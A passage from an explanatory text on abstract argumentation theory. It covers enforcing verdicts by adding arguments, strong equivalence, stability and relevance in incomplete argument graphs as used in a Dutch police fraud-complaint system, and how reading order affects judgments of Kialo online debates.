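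New arguments can also change the status of old arguments that they do not attack. In the earlier example, A and B attack each other, and B attacks C, which belongs to a circle of three arguments with D and F. Suppose C, D and F are added last. Before the addition, {A} and {B} are both stable, and afterwards only {B, D} is. A and B were both optional, but now A is rejected and B is compulsory, though none of the new arguments attacks either of them. Under the preferred semantics, both remain optional.

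Weak expansions are uncommon in moral debate, since people usually raise an argument to challenge something. Baumann and colleagues call them more of an academic exercise than a practical case. But Baumann's *What Does it Take to Enforce an Argument?* (2012) suggests they may matter in value-based argumentation, where old arguments can rest on higher values than new ones. Argument E in Hal's case, about prosecuting starving people who steal food, is an example. An audience that puts life first ignores E's attack on D, the argument that excuses a poor Hal from paying, so the earlier verdict stands. For an audience that puts property first, the attack succeeds and E replaces D in the extension, so the verdict changes.

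### Making a chosen set win

One can also choose a verdict first and then look for new arguments that would produce it. Baumann and Brewka posed this problem in 2010 and called it *enforcement*. If there are few restrictions on what people may add, such arguments almost always exist.

For any set C with no internal attacks, we can add one argument, z, that attacks every old argument outside C and that nothing attacks. The grounded, preferred and stable semantics then each give only one verdict, C together with z.

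1. Nothing attacks z, so z is in the grounded extension. Members of C don't attack one another, so any attacker of C lies outside C, where z attacks it. So z defends every member of C, and all of C joins the grounded extension.
2. No other argument can join, because z attacks all the rest and the grounded extension has no internal attacks. The grounded extension is therefore exactly C with z.
3. Every preferred extension contains the grounded one, and nothing can be added to C with z without creating a conflict. It is therefore the only preferred extension. It attacks everything outside itself, so it is stable, and since every stable extension is preferred, it is the only stable one.

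In the promise example, then, one new argument could bring back {P, R}, the outcome in which the woman leaves because of a crew that has gone. An argument that attacked both Q and S would do this, but attacking S is enough. Suppose Z is the argument that the person who reported the crew's departure was looking at a different ambulance. Z defeats S, R then defeats Q, and the only extension is {P, R, Z}, which is a sensible verdict given Z.

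Baumann worked out the smallest number of new attacks that enforcement needs. Under the preferred semantics, it is the lowest number of unanswered attackers for any set that contains the desired arguments and has no internal attacks. An attacker is unanswered if the set does not attack it back. For {P, R} the number is one, because P attacks Q but neither P nor R attacks S. Allowing new attacks among the old arguments does not change this number. The number shows which rival positions are structurally close to acceptance, but it is a poor guide to how hard they would be to defend, since one attack may require an argument that nobody can find.

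Getting an argument rejected is even easier, because one unanswered objection is enough. *From Acceptance to Rejection in Abstract Argumentation* points out that most research on enforcement concerns acceptance.

If enforcement worked this easily in real discussions, a midway verdict would be worth very little. Several restrictions make the result less alarming.

The desired set must contain no internal attacks. Adding an argument cannot make P and Q acceptable together, because an expansion never removes an attack. A normal expansion also cannot make {P, R} an extension by itself. That set does not defend itself against S now, and it never will, because any new attack must involve a new argument. Its supporters have to add a new argument, Z, and then defend Z as well.

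The effect of new arguments also depends on whether they may attack old ones. Baumann proves that in a weak expansion, where they may not, a set that lies in no stable extension can't be made part of one. The same holds for preferred extensions. A discussion that allowed only elaborations of existing arguments would prevent enforcement, but it would also exclude good objections.

The theorem also assumes that nobody replies to z. If opponents may add arguments on the same terms, they can add one that attacks z and everything else outside {Q, S}, and the same proof shows that {Q, S} then wins together with the new argument. The first side can reply in the same way. If there is no limit on what either side may say, the verdict at any moment favours whoever spoke last, as in the proverb Dung began from.

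A more practical limit comes from the content of arguments. The proof lets us draw any arrows we like from z, but a real argument attacks whatever its content conflicts with. Suppose R and S both come from bystanders, and someone tries to remove S by arguing that bystanders' reports about ambulances can't be trusted. That argument also attacks R. With both reports gone, P and Q are tied again, and {P, R} is not restored. Prakken (2023) argues more generally that formal results about expansions of bare graphs may depend on assumptions that don't hold once arguments have an internal structure. For example, an attack on one argument also counts against every larger argument that includes it. So building arguments from shared rules, as the care robot does, also limits which arguments someone can add to get a particular verdict.

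These limits disappear if people may withdraw attacks as well as add them. Baumann and colleagues report that any non-empty set of existing arguments can then be made to win without adding new ones. Changing the semantics can also change the verdict, even if the graph stays the same. In the example with A, B and the circle, A is unacceptable under the stable semantics but acceptable under the preferred semantics. Baumann and colleagues compare such a switch to trying an accused person under civil instead of criminal law, where the required evidence differs. A group that wants its verdict to depend on the arguments should therefore settle the semantics before it begins and require a reason for withdrawing an attack.

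### Why refuted arguments have to stay

In the promise example, S refutes R, and R is in none of the final extensions. Deleting R would simplify the graph without changing its preferred extensions, {P, S} and {Q, S}, or its grounded extension, {S}.

Now suppose someone raises Z, the argument about the different ambulance. Z defeats S in both graphs. In the full graph, this restores R and settles the matter in favor of P. The tidied graph has no R to restore, so P and Q remain tied. Two people who agreed on every verdict before Z was raised now disagree, because one of them had dropped an argument that both rejected.

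Oikarinen and Woltran (2010), in *Characterizing Strong Equivalence for Argumentation Frameworks*, asked when two graphs with the same extensions under a semantics will still have the same extensions as each other after any arguments and attacks are added to both. They call such graphs *strongly equivalent* under that semantics. They begin with two graphs that are not strongly equivalent, each with three arguments in a circle. In the first, X attacks Y, Y attacks Z, and Z attacks X. In the second, all the attacks are reversed. Both have the empty set as their only preferred extension, but if a new argument attacks Y, the first graph accepts Z and the second accepts X.

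If no argument attacks itself, two graphs are strongly equivalent under the grounded, preferred or stable semantics only if they are identical. Adding a new argument like the one used for enforcement shows why.

Suppose first that one graph contains an argument *a* that the other lacks. We add to both graphs a new argument that nothing attacks and that attacks everything except *a*. The verdict is then *a* and the new argument in the graph with *a*, and only the new argument in the other.

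Suppose instead that both graphs have the same arguments, but *a* attacks *b* only in the first. Add a new argument that attacks everything except *a* and *b*, which leaves only those two and any attacks between them to consider. If *b* attacks *a* in neither graph, only *a* is accepted in the first and both are accepted in the second. If *b* attacks *a* in both, there is a tie in the first and *b* is accepted in the second. If *b* attacks *a* only in the first, there is a tie in the first and both are accepted in the second. If *b* attacks *a* only in the second, *a* is accepted in the first and *b* in the second. The verdicts differ in every case, so for any difference between the graphs, some new argument would make their verdicts differ, even if they match now.

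Oikarinen and Woltran show that the requirement is just as strict if the two graphs need to agree only on which arguments belong to some extension, or only on which belong to all of them. Under the preferred semantics, it also stays the same if people can add only new attacks between existing arguments.

One can delete some of the attacks made by self-attacking arguments while keeping the arguments themselves in the graph. Under the stable semantics, one can always delete a self-attacking argument's attack on another argument. No extension can contain the attacker, so its attacks never help an extension attack the arguments outside it. Under the preferred semantics such an attack may still matter, as in the earlier case where *a* attacks itself and keeps *b* from being accepted. One may delete the attack only if *b* attacks *a* back or also attacks itself.

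No losing argument can safely be discarded while people are still free to add anything. We could discard R if we were sure that nobody would ever have grounds to attack S, but that is a judgement about the future of the debate, which the graph doesn't contain. Anyone who relies on the method therefore has to keep a full record. A committee that minutes only the arguments it accepted will lack part of what it needs to revise its verdict correctly.

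Buraglio, Dvořák and Woltran (2026) show in *On Strong Equivalence Notions in Logic Programming and Abstract Argumentation* that the form in which people record an argument can cause the same trouble. They compare argument graphs with logic programs, which are lists of rules such as "conclude this unless that". In their example, a detective has two suspects, X and Y, for a murder that one person committed. Witnesses saw both suspects far from the scene, so an alibi attacks the case against each of them, and the two cases attack each other. The only stable extension contains the alibi. A later witness then testifies that the alibi's source was drunk that night, which undermines the alibi. There are now two stable extensions, one in which X is guilty and one in which Y is.

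A logic program can represent the detective's first state of knowledge and give the same answer. But it stores the alibi as a plain fact, and adding a rule that the alibi fails if the witness was drunk does not remove that fact. The updated program therefore accepts both the drunkenness and the alibi. Buraglio and colleagues fix this with a new kind of update, called rule refinement, that matches the way an argument graph grows. They also let a graph record an attack from an argument that nobody has made yet. This is useful for moral reasoning. When the woman first hears about the ambulance crew, she could note that R would fail if the crew left. She would then know what could overturn her decision before anyone told her it had happened.

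### Verdicts before the last argument

In the promise example, the finished graph has the same extensions whatever order the arguments are added in, but the verdict is much less stable before all four have been added. The table shows what the woman would do after any three of them if she followed the grounded extension.

| Argument still to come | Grounded extension so far | What she does |
|---|---|---|
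| S | {P, R} | goes to her friend |
| Q | {P, S} | goes to her friend |
| P | {Q, S} | stays with the stranger |
| R | {S} | undecided |

Each of these cases covers six of the 24 possible orders. In 18 of the 24, the first three arguments settle what she should do, and adding the fourth leaves it unsettled.

Hearing more arguments doesn't by itself make a verdict less likely to be overturned. In a debate where each new argument attacks only the one before it, the opening argument is acceptable when the number of arguments is odd and rejected when it is even. Each new argument therefore reverses the verdict on the opening one, however long the debate has already run. All three semantics give the same verdict at every stage because the graph has no cycles.

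A chain of unanswered replies is an extreme case, and how often real debates behave like one is an empirical question. But a clear verdict on an unfinished graph isn't evidence that the verdict will last. To judge whether it will, the woman would need to know something about the arguments she hasn't heard yet, such as whether anyone could still have news of the ambulance.

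## Police complaints and when further arguments stop mattering

Police officers who take complaints about online trade fraud usually know in advance what relevant information could still come up, because the law and their own guidelines largely determine which facts matter. The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of these complaints a year, many about sellers who take the money and send nothing. Their static web form failed to collect a lot of information, so analysts had to contact people for it. In *A.I. for Online Criminal Complaints*, Bex, Peters and Testerink describe a mismatch between the reports the police want and the stories people tell.

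The police and Utrecht University built a system that asks for missing information and stops when no possible answer could change its advice. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024) gives the fullest account of it. In one of its examples, Ann tells an officer that she has waited three months for a product, but doesn't say whether she paid. If she didn't pay, she is not a victim of fraud whatever else she adds, so the officer can stop asking questions. If she did pay, he has to ask more.

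### Possible arguments and completions

In an *incomplete argument graph*, each argument and attack is either certain or possible. A *completion* includes or leaves out each possible item, producing an ordinary argument graph. An attack is left out if either of its arguments is. An argument that is certain is *stable* if it has the same status in every completion. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2024) studies how hard it is to answer questions about incomplete argument graphs.

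Suppose the woman has heard only two arguments, P for keeping the promise and Q for staying with the stranger, and these attack each other. She knows that two more might turn up. R, that an ambulance crew is with the stranger, would attack Q, and S, that the crew has been called away, would attack R. Either, both or neither could turn up, so there are four completions.

| R | S | Grounded extension | Status of P |
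|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | {} | undecided |
| present | absent | {P, R} | accepted |
| absent | present | {S} | undecided |
| present | present | {S} | undecided |

P is not stable, so she should keep asking. If she learns that S holds, only the last two completions remain. P is undecided in both, so learning about R wouldn't change that. P is now stable, although she still doesn't know what to do. More arguments from her list won't help, so she needs some other way to break the tie.

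A possible argument is *relevant* to P if settling it could be a necessary step towards making P stable. Under a test that Odekerken proves correct, adding an argument is relevant to P's acceptance if, for some way of settling everything else, P is accepted with that argument and not without it. Leaving an argument out is relevant if the reverse holds. Here, the presence of R and the absence of S are both relevant to P's acceptance. Relevance changes as answers come in. If the woman finds out that no crew ever came, S has nothing to attack, so she needn't ask about it. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) extends the idea from single arguments to whole sets.

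Stopping only when an argument's status is stable also keeps the order of questions from affecting the result. If the list of possible arguments is complete and the answers are true, the graph she would have after asking every question is one of the completions still open, so an argument with the same status in all of them already has its final status. Someone who leaves a debate early for any other reason has no such assurance. Suppose the crew did come and has since left. She can stop after one answer if she asks about S first, but she needs both answers if she asks about R first. P ends up undecided either way.

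### Checking millions of possibilities

The police system builds its arguments from possible facts. The complainant describes what happened in her own words. The system uses text patterns to pick out facts, such as whether she paid, and she can correct any mistakes. It then applies 43 rules, which the developers drew up with police experts and the Dutch Public Prosecution Service. The top rule rests on Article 326 of the Criminal Code, which defines fraud as misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. The conclusions are seven possible follow-up actions, such as accepting the complaint, rejecting it or consulting a human expert. While the status of any of these is unstable, the system asks the relevant question with the highest priority.

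*Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, by Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, studies stability and relevance for arguments built from rules in this way. Starting from facts excludes impossible combinations, such as an argument that relies on her having paid alongside one that relies on her not having paid.

The system can ask about fifteen facts, each of which may turn out true, false or unknown, so there are still 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, combinations. Ruling out further conflicts, such as a fake proof of delivery for someone who never ordered a package, leaves 5,443,200. Odekerken timed a program that goes through every combination. It took over 2.5 seconds on a toy example with eight open facts, and she estimates that it would take an hour and a half with fifteen and more than two weeks with twenty.

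Her complexity results suggest that no method can be fast on every input.

| Setting | Current status | Stability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument graph, grounded semantics | P | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Argument graph, sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |
| ASPIC+, grounded semantics | P | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Under the grounded semantics, an argument is not stable if its status differs in even one completion, but no known method always finds such a completion quickly. In the polynomial hierarchy, Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP and Σ₃ᵖ is two levels above. Relevance is harder to determine in ASPIC+ than in a bare graph because the facts must be consistent with one another.

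Odekerken, Bex and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry*, therefore use an approximation. For each statement, the algorithm keeps track of four possible outcomes:

- there is no argument for the statement;
- the grounded extension contains an argument for it;
- there are arguments for it, but the grounded extension attacks them all;
- an unresolved conflict blocks it.

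The algorithm starts with the facts and crosses off the outcomes that the answers so far have ruled out. It then works through the rules towards the conclusions, crossing off more outcomes. A statement with only one outcome left counts as stable. Since the algorithm never restores an outcome, it finishes in polynomial time.

The stability check never reports that a statement is stable when it isn't, but it sometimes fails to recognise stability, and the system may then ask a needless question. The police prefer collecting too much information to making a wrong decision. This is also the better kind of error for order-independence, because the order of the questions could affect the advice if the system stopped too soon.

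One of Odekerken's examples shows how the algorithm misses a stable case. A complainant has received money and has sent none. Under the example's rules, a victim of fraud must have kept his side of the deal without getting what the other side owed him. If this man was the buyer, he hasn't paid, and if he was the seller, he has been paid, so no argument for fraud is possible. The algorithm still treats fraud as possible because it doesn't check whether all the premises of a potential argument can be true together. It therefore combines the rule for a seller who sent the goods with the rule for a buyer who never got any.

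Such misses were rare in her tests. On randomly generated rule sets, the algorithm mislabelled 69 of 117,521 stable statements, about 0.06%. An exact method, which uses a general-purpose logic solver, was faster on the larger rule sets. On the police's own rules, both took less than a hundredth of a second on average. The exact method can still take exponential time in the worst case, but the approximation was less necessary here than that worst case implies.

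Finding the relevant questions remains harder. On random rule sets with 100 statements, the exact method finished within a minute in only 58 of 100 cases. The deployed system uses a separate shortcut to find relevant questions. Odekerken says it works well for the fraud rules, but she has not tested it on rule sets in general.

### Results since 2019

The system went live on the police website in September 2019, and by the time of Odekerken's thesis, people had used it more than 300,000 times. Analysts assess the submitted complaints, typically without relying on the system's advice, and agree with it in around 85% of cases. In a pop-up poll straight after use, people rated the system 4.3 out of 5 on average. *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register last changed in November 2025, lists the tool as in use. People can file a complaint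 regardless of the advice, and the police process every complaint they receive.

These figures provide little evidence about the stopping rule. The 85% leaves out anyone who took the advice not to file, and agreement depends on the quality of the rules as well as on when the questions stopped. The poll covers only people who chose to answer it. Neither figure measures how many questions the system avoided asking.

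According to Odekerken, one reason analysts disagree with the system is that the police may know more by the time an analyst decides. For example, they may have investigated the web shop after earlier complaints and found it fraudulent. The system's advice can therefore change because of information from other people, even when it is stable against anything the complainant might add.

The developers also extended the rules to cover attempted fraud, in which the buyer sees through the scam in time and doesn't pay. Under the extended rules, Ann's answer that she hadn't paid would no longer be enough to end the questioning. The police don't accept a fraud complaint until five days after the promised delivery date, and the experts found it hard to decide whether that delay should also apply to an attempt. Even with a statute and a form, people had to decide which arguments count as objections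 to which others.

### Listing the objections to a moral verdict

Ethics has no such form. If people may raise any argument, no accepted argument is stable, because a new one can always defeat it, as the results on enforcement show. An accepted argument can still be stable relative to a stated list of possible objections.

In the case of Hal, who took Carla's insulin, we can treat arguments A to D as certain and the three later ones as possible: E, that we prosecute starving people who steal food; F, that Hal has put Carla's life in danger; and G, that she has plenty of insulin. Including or leaving out each of these three gives eight completions. People who put property first accept A, Hal's justification, in all eight, because C, the argument about compensation, defeats both B and F, and nothing on the list defeats C for them. People who put life first accept A in six and reject it in the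 two that contain F without G. To judge A, the first group doesn't need to discuss any of the three possible arguments. The second group should find out whether Carla is in danger and how much insulin she has, but doesn't need to discuss E.

An objection can be merely possible even if people can already state it. F and G are possible because they depend on facts that nobody has checked. With E, people know the facts about prosecutions but may disagree about whether these count against excusing a poor man from paying. They can mark the attack as possible and see whether the dispute matters. Here it doesn't, so they don't need to argue about criminal justice.

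The guarantee for people who put property first is easy to overturn, though. The list leaves out the argument that Hal has no money. Because this is a statement of fact, it would defeat C for every audience, and B would then defeat A for people who put property first. So a verdict can survive every combination of the listed objections and still be overturned by an obvious objection missing from the list.

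Adding possible objections to the list can make stability harder to achieve but never easier, because every earlier completion is still possible if the new objections are left out. If the list is empty, every verdict is already stable. Anyone who wants to close a discussion therefore has a reason to keep the list short, so critics of the verdict should help write it.

Odekerken makes such a list for her own claim that argument-based systems are useful in law enforcement. She lays out her case as a structured argument and names three objections that might arise in future uses: experts may find the rules hard to maintain, the rule sets may become too large, and there may be too many relevant questions to ask. For each, she identifies the step it would attack and the research that might answer it. Another police system she describes, which helps analysts classify suspicious web shops, similarly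 presents its advice along with further information that would change it, such as the discovery that payments go to a foreign bank account. A committee could report a moral verdict in the same way.

The most important objection in ethics is often one that nobody has thought of yet. But every deliberation has to stop somewhere, and people who stop because they have run out of time or feel sure have no guarantee. I think a guarantee that covers only the listed objections is better than none, provided that people publish the list with the verdict. The order in which they settle those objections cannot change a stable verdict, although the order in which ideas occurred to them may have influenced what they listed. They also know when to reopen the question, because a stable verdict stands even if a listed objection turns out to hold, while an unlisted one calls for a new check.

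## Online debates judged after partial reading

Most people who read a long online debate stop when they run out of time, even if the remaining comments could change their verdict. The order in which they read determines which part of the argument graph they see. In *Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates*, Young, Joglekar and colleagues (2021) measured how far a reader's verdict at each point in their reading differs from the verdict on the whole debate.

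The data come from Kialo, a website where people argue about a thesis by posting short claims. Each claim replies to one other claim, and its author labels it pro or con. Moderators check the labels, remove duplicates and ask for a single point per claim. A Kialo debate is therefore a tree of arguments with the thesis at its root, so researchers don't have to work out from ordinary prose which claims attack which. Many of the debates are moral. *Who has the last word?*, a related study by Boschi, Young and colleagues (2021), lists ethics as the second most common topic label on the site, after politics.

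Young and colleagues downloaded nearly all the debates on Kialo up to March 2019, 1,056 in total. They deleted claims with no text and links in which a reply was dated earlier than the claim it answered. This left 49,040 trees, most of them tiny. They kept the 4,365 with at least ten arguments, which average about 29 each. The deletions cut many debates into pieces, so there are four times as many kept trees as debates, and the root of a tree is often not the debate's original thesis.

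### Turning support into attack

An argument graph that records support as well as attack is called *bipolar*. Dung's rules handle only attacks, so Young and colleagues use two conversion rules from Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex to replace the supports with extra attacks.

- If X attacks Y, and Y supports Z, then X also attacks Z.
- If X supports Y, and Y attacks Z, then X also attacks Z.

Both rules also apply when the support runs through a chain of claims. The running example has five arguments with no content, which we can fill in with claims about eating meat.

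| Argument | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|
| a | People should stop eating meat. | thesis |
| b | Farming animals for meat is cruel. | supports a |
| c | Farmers can raise animals without cruelty. | attacks b |
| d | Some small farms already do. | supports c |
| e | Most farm animals live in cramped sheds. | supports b |

The conversion gives three attacks: c attacks b, c attacks a, and d attacks b. Nothing attacks c, d or e, so the extension is {c, d, e}. It is the only extension because a tree has no cycles and the conversion doesn't create any.

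Suppose two people both start with the thesis, a, and follow each thread to its end before going back. They next read b, which has two replies, c and e. The first person reads the oldest reply first, so their order is a, b, e, c, d. The second reads the most liked reply first, so their order is a, b, c, d, e. After each comment, we can compute the extension of the part each person has read and compare it with the final extension. We measure the overlap with the *Jaccard coefficient*, which is the number of arguments in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

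| Comments read | Accepted, oldest first | Overlap | Accepted, most liked first | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a} | 0 | {a} | 0 |
| 2 | {a, b} | 0 | {a, b} | 0 |
| 3 | {a, b, e} | 0.20 | {c} | 0.33 |
| 4 | {c, e} | 0.67 | {c, d} | 0.67 |
| 5 | {c, d, e} | 1 | {c, d, e} | 1 |

If both readers stop after three comments, the first accepts the thesis that people should stop eating meat and the second rejects it, but they agree if they finish. Averaged over the whole reading, including the zero before the first comment, the overlap is 0.31 for the first reader and 0.33 for the second. These averages are close despite the opposite verdicts after three comments because the measure gives the thesis no more weight than any other claim.

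The overlap can also be low without any misjudgement, because people can't accept claims they haven't read. If a debate ends with fifteen accepted arguments, nobody can score above a third after reading five comments. Young and colleagues therefore compare each score with that of a debate in which every reply supports the comment it answers. Every comment is then accepted, so the overlap after n of N comments is n/N, which averages 0.5 over the whole reading.

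### Four reading orders

Young and colleagues tested two orders based on time and two based on likes. Kialo has no like button, so both like-based orders use users' ratings of a claim's impact, from 0 to 4. One converts the ratings to an even scale from 0 to 1, so that a 2 counts as 0.5, and averages them. The other weights each rating by how often people gave it across all the debates. This is odd because a 3 then counts for less than a 2, which people gave slightly more often.

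| Reading order | Average overlap, compared with 0.5 | Average overlap | Overlap after five comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first, ignoring threads | −0.107 | 0.393 | 0.150 |
| Oldest first, thread by thread | −0.067 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| Most liked first (equal steps), thread by thread | −0.052 | 0.448 | 0.200 |
| Most liked first (weighted by frequency), thread by thread | −0.053 | 0.447 | 0.200 |

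All the figures are medians over the 4,365 trees. The differences are statistically significant, except the one between the two versions of reading by likes. Young and colleagues correctly conclude that reading by likes is better than reading by time, but the gain is only about 0.015, compared with 0.040 for following threads instead of jumping between them. The calculation assumes that readers understand everything they read, so the gain from following threads doesn't come from replies making more sense next to the claims they answer.

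### Claims that nobody has answered

These scores use the verdict on the whole debate as the right answer. But Dung's rules accept any claim without a reply, and Boschi and colleagues show how much the verdict depends on this. In their model, a claim is accepted if all its supporting replies are accepted and all its attacking replies are rejected. Suppose every claim except those at the bottom of the tree has exactly two replies, and let q be the share of replies that support. If p′ is the probability that a claim one level down is accepted, the probability for the claim above it is (q·p′ + (1 − q)(1 − p′))². Claims at the bottom have no replies, so their probability is 1.

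| Share of supporting replies | One level above the bottom | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

When most replies are supportive, claims near the thesis have a low chance of acceptance, because a single successful attack anywhere below them can defeat them. When most replies are attacks, the chance of acceptance alternately rises and falls from one level to the next. Boschi and colleagues prove that the same patterns hold whenever the number of replies follows the same distribution at every level above the bottom.

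Most Kialo debates are fairly balanced, with between 40% and 60% supporting replies. In these debates, the share of accepted claims at each level closely follows the share of claims that nobody has answered. Unanswered claims still affect the results when they are left out of the count, because they determine whether the claims above them are accepted. Boschi and colleagues point out that deep claims may lack replies simply because people get tired. Someone who reads a whole debate therefore learns which claims are accepted given the replies so far, and this may depend a good deal on where people stopped arguing.

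For debates in which over 80% of replies support the claim they answer, Boschi and colleagues suggest reading the deepest claims first, because more of them are accepted. A reader would see many accepted claims this way, but would have to read details, about farm sheds for example, before learning what the debate was about.

### Strength instead of acceptance

Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates*, repeated the investigation with a different way of judging the graph. They object that the conversion loses information about support. If one argument attacks a thesis and two others support it, the conversion deletes both supports, and the thesis is rejected. They also object that a single new argument can abruptly reverse the verdict on many others, which they compare to Christmas tree lights switching on and off.

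They use *gradual semantics*, which gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. Each argument starts with an initial strength, which its supporters raise and its attackers lower. One of the three versions they test is DF-QuAD (short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate"). Write s₀(a) for the initial strength of argument a and s(a) for its final strength. The combined strength of its attackers b₁, b₂ and so on is

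att(a) = 1 − (1 − s(b₁)) × (1 − s(b₂)) × …

and sup(a) is the same calculation for its supporters. Either is 0 if there are none. Then:

- if att(a) ≥ sup(a), s(a) = s₀(a) − s₀(a) × (att(a) − sup(a));
- if sup(a) > att(a), s(a) = s₀(a) + (1 − s₀(a)) × (sup(a) − att(a)).

Suppose all the initial strengths are 0.5 in the case with one attacker and two supporters. The attack has strength 0.5, and the combined support has strength 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The thesis's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.625, whereas the older method rejects the thesis.

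The earlier chain, in which each new argument attacks only the one before it, shows how this affects abrupt reversals. Every argument again starts at 0.5. With two arguments, the opening one falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With three, its attacker falls to 0.25, so the opening argument ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The last column gives the corresponding strengths under the quadratic energy model, another of the three versions.

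| Arguments in the chain | Opening argument under Dung's rules | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepted | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | rejected | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| 3 | accepted | 0.375 | 0.431 |
| 4 | rejected | 0.313 | 0.422 |
| 5 | accepted | 0.344 | 0.425 |
| 6 | rejected | 0.328 | 0.424 |

Under Dung's rules, the sixth argument matters as much as the second. Under DF-QuAD, each new argument has half the effect of the one before, so someone who stops reading early makes only a small error. Under the Euler-based semantics, strengths hardly change after the third argument. The final strengths still depend only on the finished graph and the initial strengths, so people who read everything end with the same strengths whatever order they read it in.

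*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) describes DF-QuAD and the quadratic energy model as two of the most popular gradual semantics. Only the quadratic energy model is strictly monotonic, which roughly means that an extra attack always has some effect. Under DF-QuAD, once one attacker has strength 1, further attackers make no difference.

### What can be said for the older method

The objection about support is strong. The conversion can even make support harmful. In the meat example, c attacks the thesis only because it attacks b, a reason someone gave for the thesis. A thesis with ten good reasons and one refuted reason is rejected, although it would have stood if nobody had mentioned the refuted one. Boschi and colleagues acknowledge that this treats every supporting claim as necessary for the claim it supports. They defend it as a cautious policy for online discussions, where misinformation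 is common and trust is low. But people usually offer several independent reasons for a moral view, and the failure of one does not refute the others.

The conversion isn't consistently cautious either. Suppose a sixth argument, f, refutes c, and nobody answers f. The thesis is then accepted, because c was its only attacker. But b, the thesis's only direct supporter, is still rejected because d attacks it, even though d was only put forward to support c. Accepting the thesis while rejecting b is hard to reconcile with treating b as necessary.

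The objection about abrupt changes is weaker, because sometimes one new argument should change the whole result. In the promise example, the news that the ambulance crew has left removes the reason for leaving the stranger, so lowering that reason's strength from 0.5 to 0.25 would not be enough. DF-QuAD can lower it to 0, but only if the news has strength 1. Someone has to supply that number, whereas the older method needs no numbers.

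With numerical strengths, the result again depends on how people divide up their arguments. Under DF-QuAD, one attacker of strength 0.5 lowers a target claim from 0.5 to 0.25. If someone splits that attacker into two claims of strength 0.5 each, the target falls to 0.125. The older method rejects the target in both cases. Kialo's moderators reduce this risk by removing duplicates, but they also ask people to split compound points into separate claims.

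Young (2021), in *Likes as Argument Strength for Online Debates*, noted that the first study had used likes only to decide the reading order, and proposed to test whether its result would hold if likes also counted towards an argument's strength. Thieyre and colleagues set the initial strengths using the version of likes with equal steps. One of the largest debates in their data asks whether eating meat is wrong. A con claim that meat is delicious and gives many people pleasure received 185 votes, including 66 for the lowest rating and 45 for the highest. Although the voters disagreed sharply, the claim's initial strength is 0.42, close to that of a claim that everyone finds middling.

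Most claims have far fewer votes, and at least half have none and start at 0.5. The lack of votes may also help explain why likes made so little difference in the earlier study, where claims with equal scores appeared in order of age.

### Reading across or reading down

Thieyre and colleagues collected 2,959 public debates with 377,182 claims, after removing archived material that Kialo no longer displays. The median debate has 56 claims and the largest 3,539. They simulated seven ways of reading, the first three of which come from the earlier study.

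| How the reader moves through the tree | How she chooses among replies |
|---|---|
| ignores threads | oldest first |
| follows each thread to its end | oldest first |
| follows each thread to its end | most liked first |
| follows each thread to its end | alternates pro and con |
| reads level by level (breadth-first) | alternates pro and con |
| reads all replies to a claim, then goes deeper into one | alternates pro and con |
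| as in the row above, but finishes the first three levels before going deeper | alternates pro and con |

A reader who alternates takes the most liked pro, then the most liked con, then the second most liked pro, and so on.

At each point, Thieyre and colleagues compare the strengths the reader would calculate with the final ones. They measure the typical size of the error, the share of claim pairs she ranks in the wrong order, and the overlap between the claims she puts above 0.5 and those that finish above it. All three measures cover only claims she has already read. The main results count only the thesis and its direct replies, an average of just under nine claims per debate. Thieyre and colleagues justify this by citing research that found people on participatory platforms mainly look for assessments and arguments about their own proposal.

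Breadth-first reading with alternating pros and cons does best on every measure under all three semantics. The version that finishes the first three levels before going deeper comes second. A typical breadth-first reader has the thesis and its direct replies in their final order after reading 17% to 50% of the debate, depending on the semantics.

This result follows partly from the set-up. Breadth-first reading starts with the claims that count and then moves to their replies. Under gradual semantics, as the chain shows, deeper claims have less and less effect, so it would be surprising if reading down a single thread did better. The percentages are still useful as an indication of how much of a debate someone can skip without getting the main points in the wrong order.

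Alternating pros and cons also helps readers who follow threads to the end, because a claim's strength depends on the balance between its supporters and attackers, and a reader who sees mostly one side misjudges it. Reading in order of age is especially risky. Under DF-QuAD, the estimates of a reader who uses this order get worse at first, and the error peaks when she has read 11% to 12% of the debate. At that point, 62% of the claims she has added are pros, compared with 54% for the breadth-first reader.

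Thieyre and colleagues suggest that the person who starts a debate often believes the thesis and posts the first claims in its favour, then more claims to support those. This seems plausible, but they call it a conjecture, and to protect users' privacy they did not keep a record of who wrote each claim. If they are right, people who read the claims from oldest to newest pick up a bias from the order of posting. Someone who reads only the oldest tenth of the claims in a moral debate would mostly see the opening case for one side.

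When every claim in the debate counts equally, the ranking of reading orders reverses. Thieyre and colleagues find that following threads to the end then gives the smallest error, as the earlier study would suggest. That study did not test breadth-first reading, so its conclusion that reading by likes is better than reading by age does not conflict with their results. The best order depends on what the reader wants to judge. Reading the main reasons on both sides before going into detail suits someone deciding whether to give up meat, while following a single thread to its end suits someone checking whether farmers can raise animals without cruelty.

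Website designers make the same choice for all their readers. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (Janssens and van de Putte, 2026) discusses how to decide which policy proposals appear at the top of platforms where citizens post, comment and vote on them.

### Where the initial strengths come from

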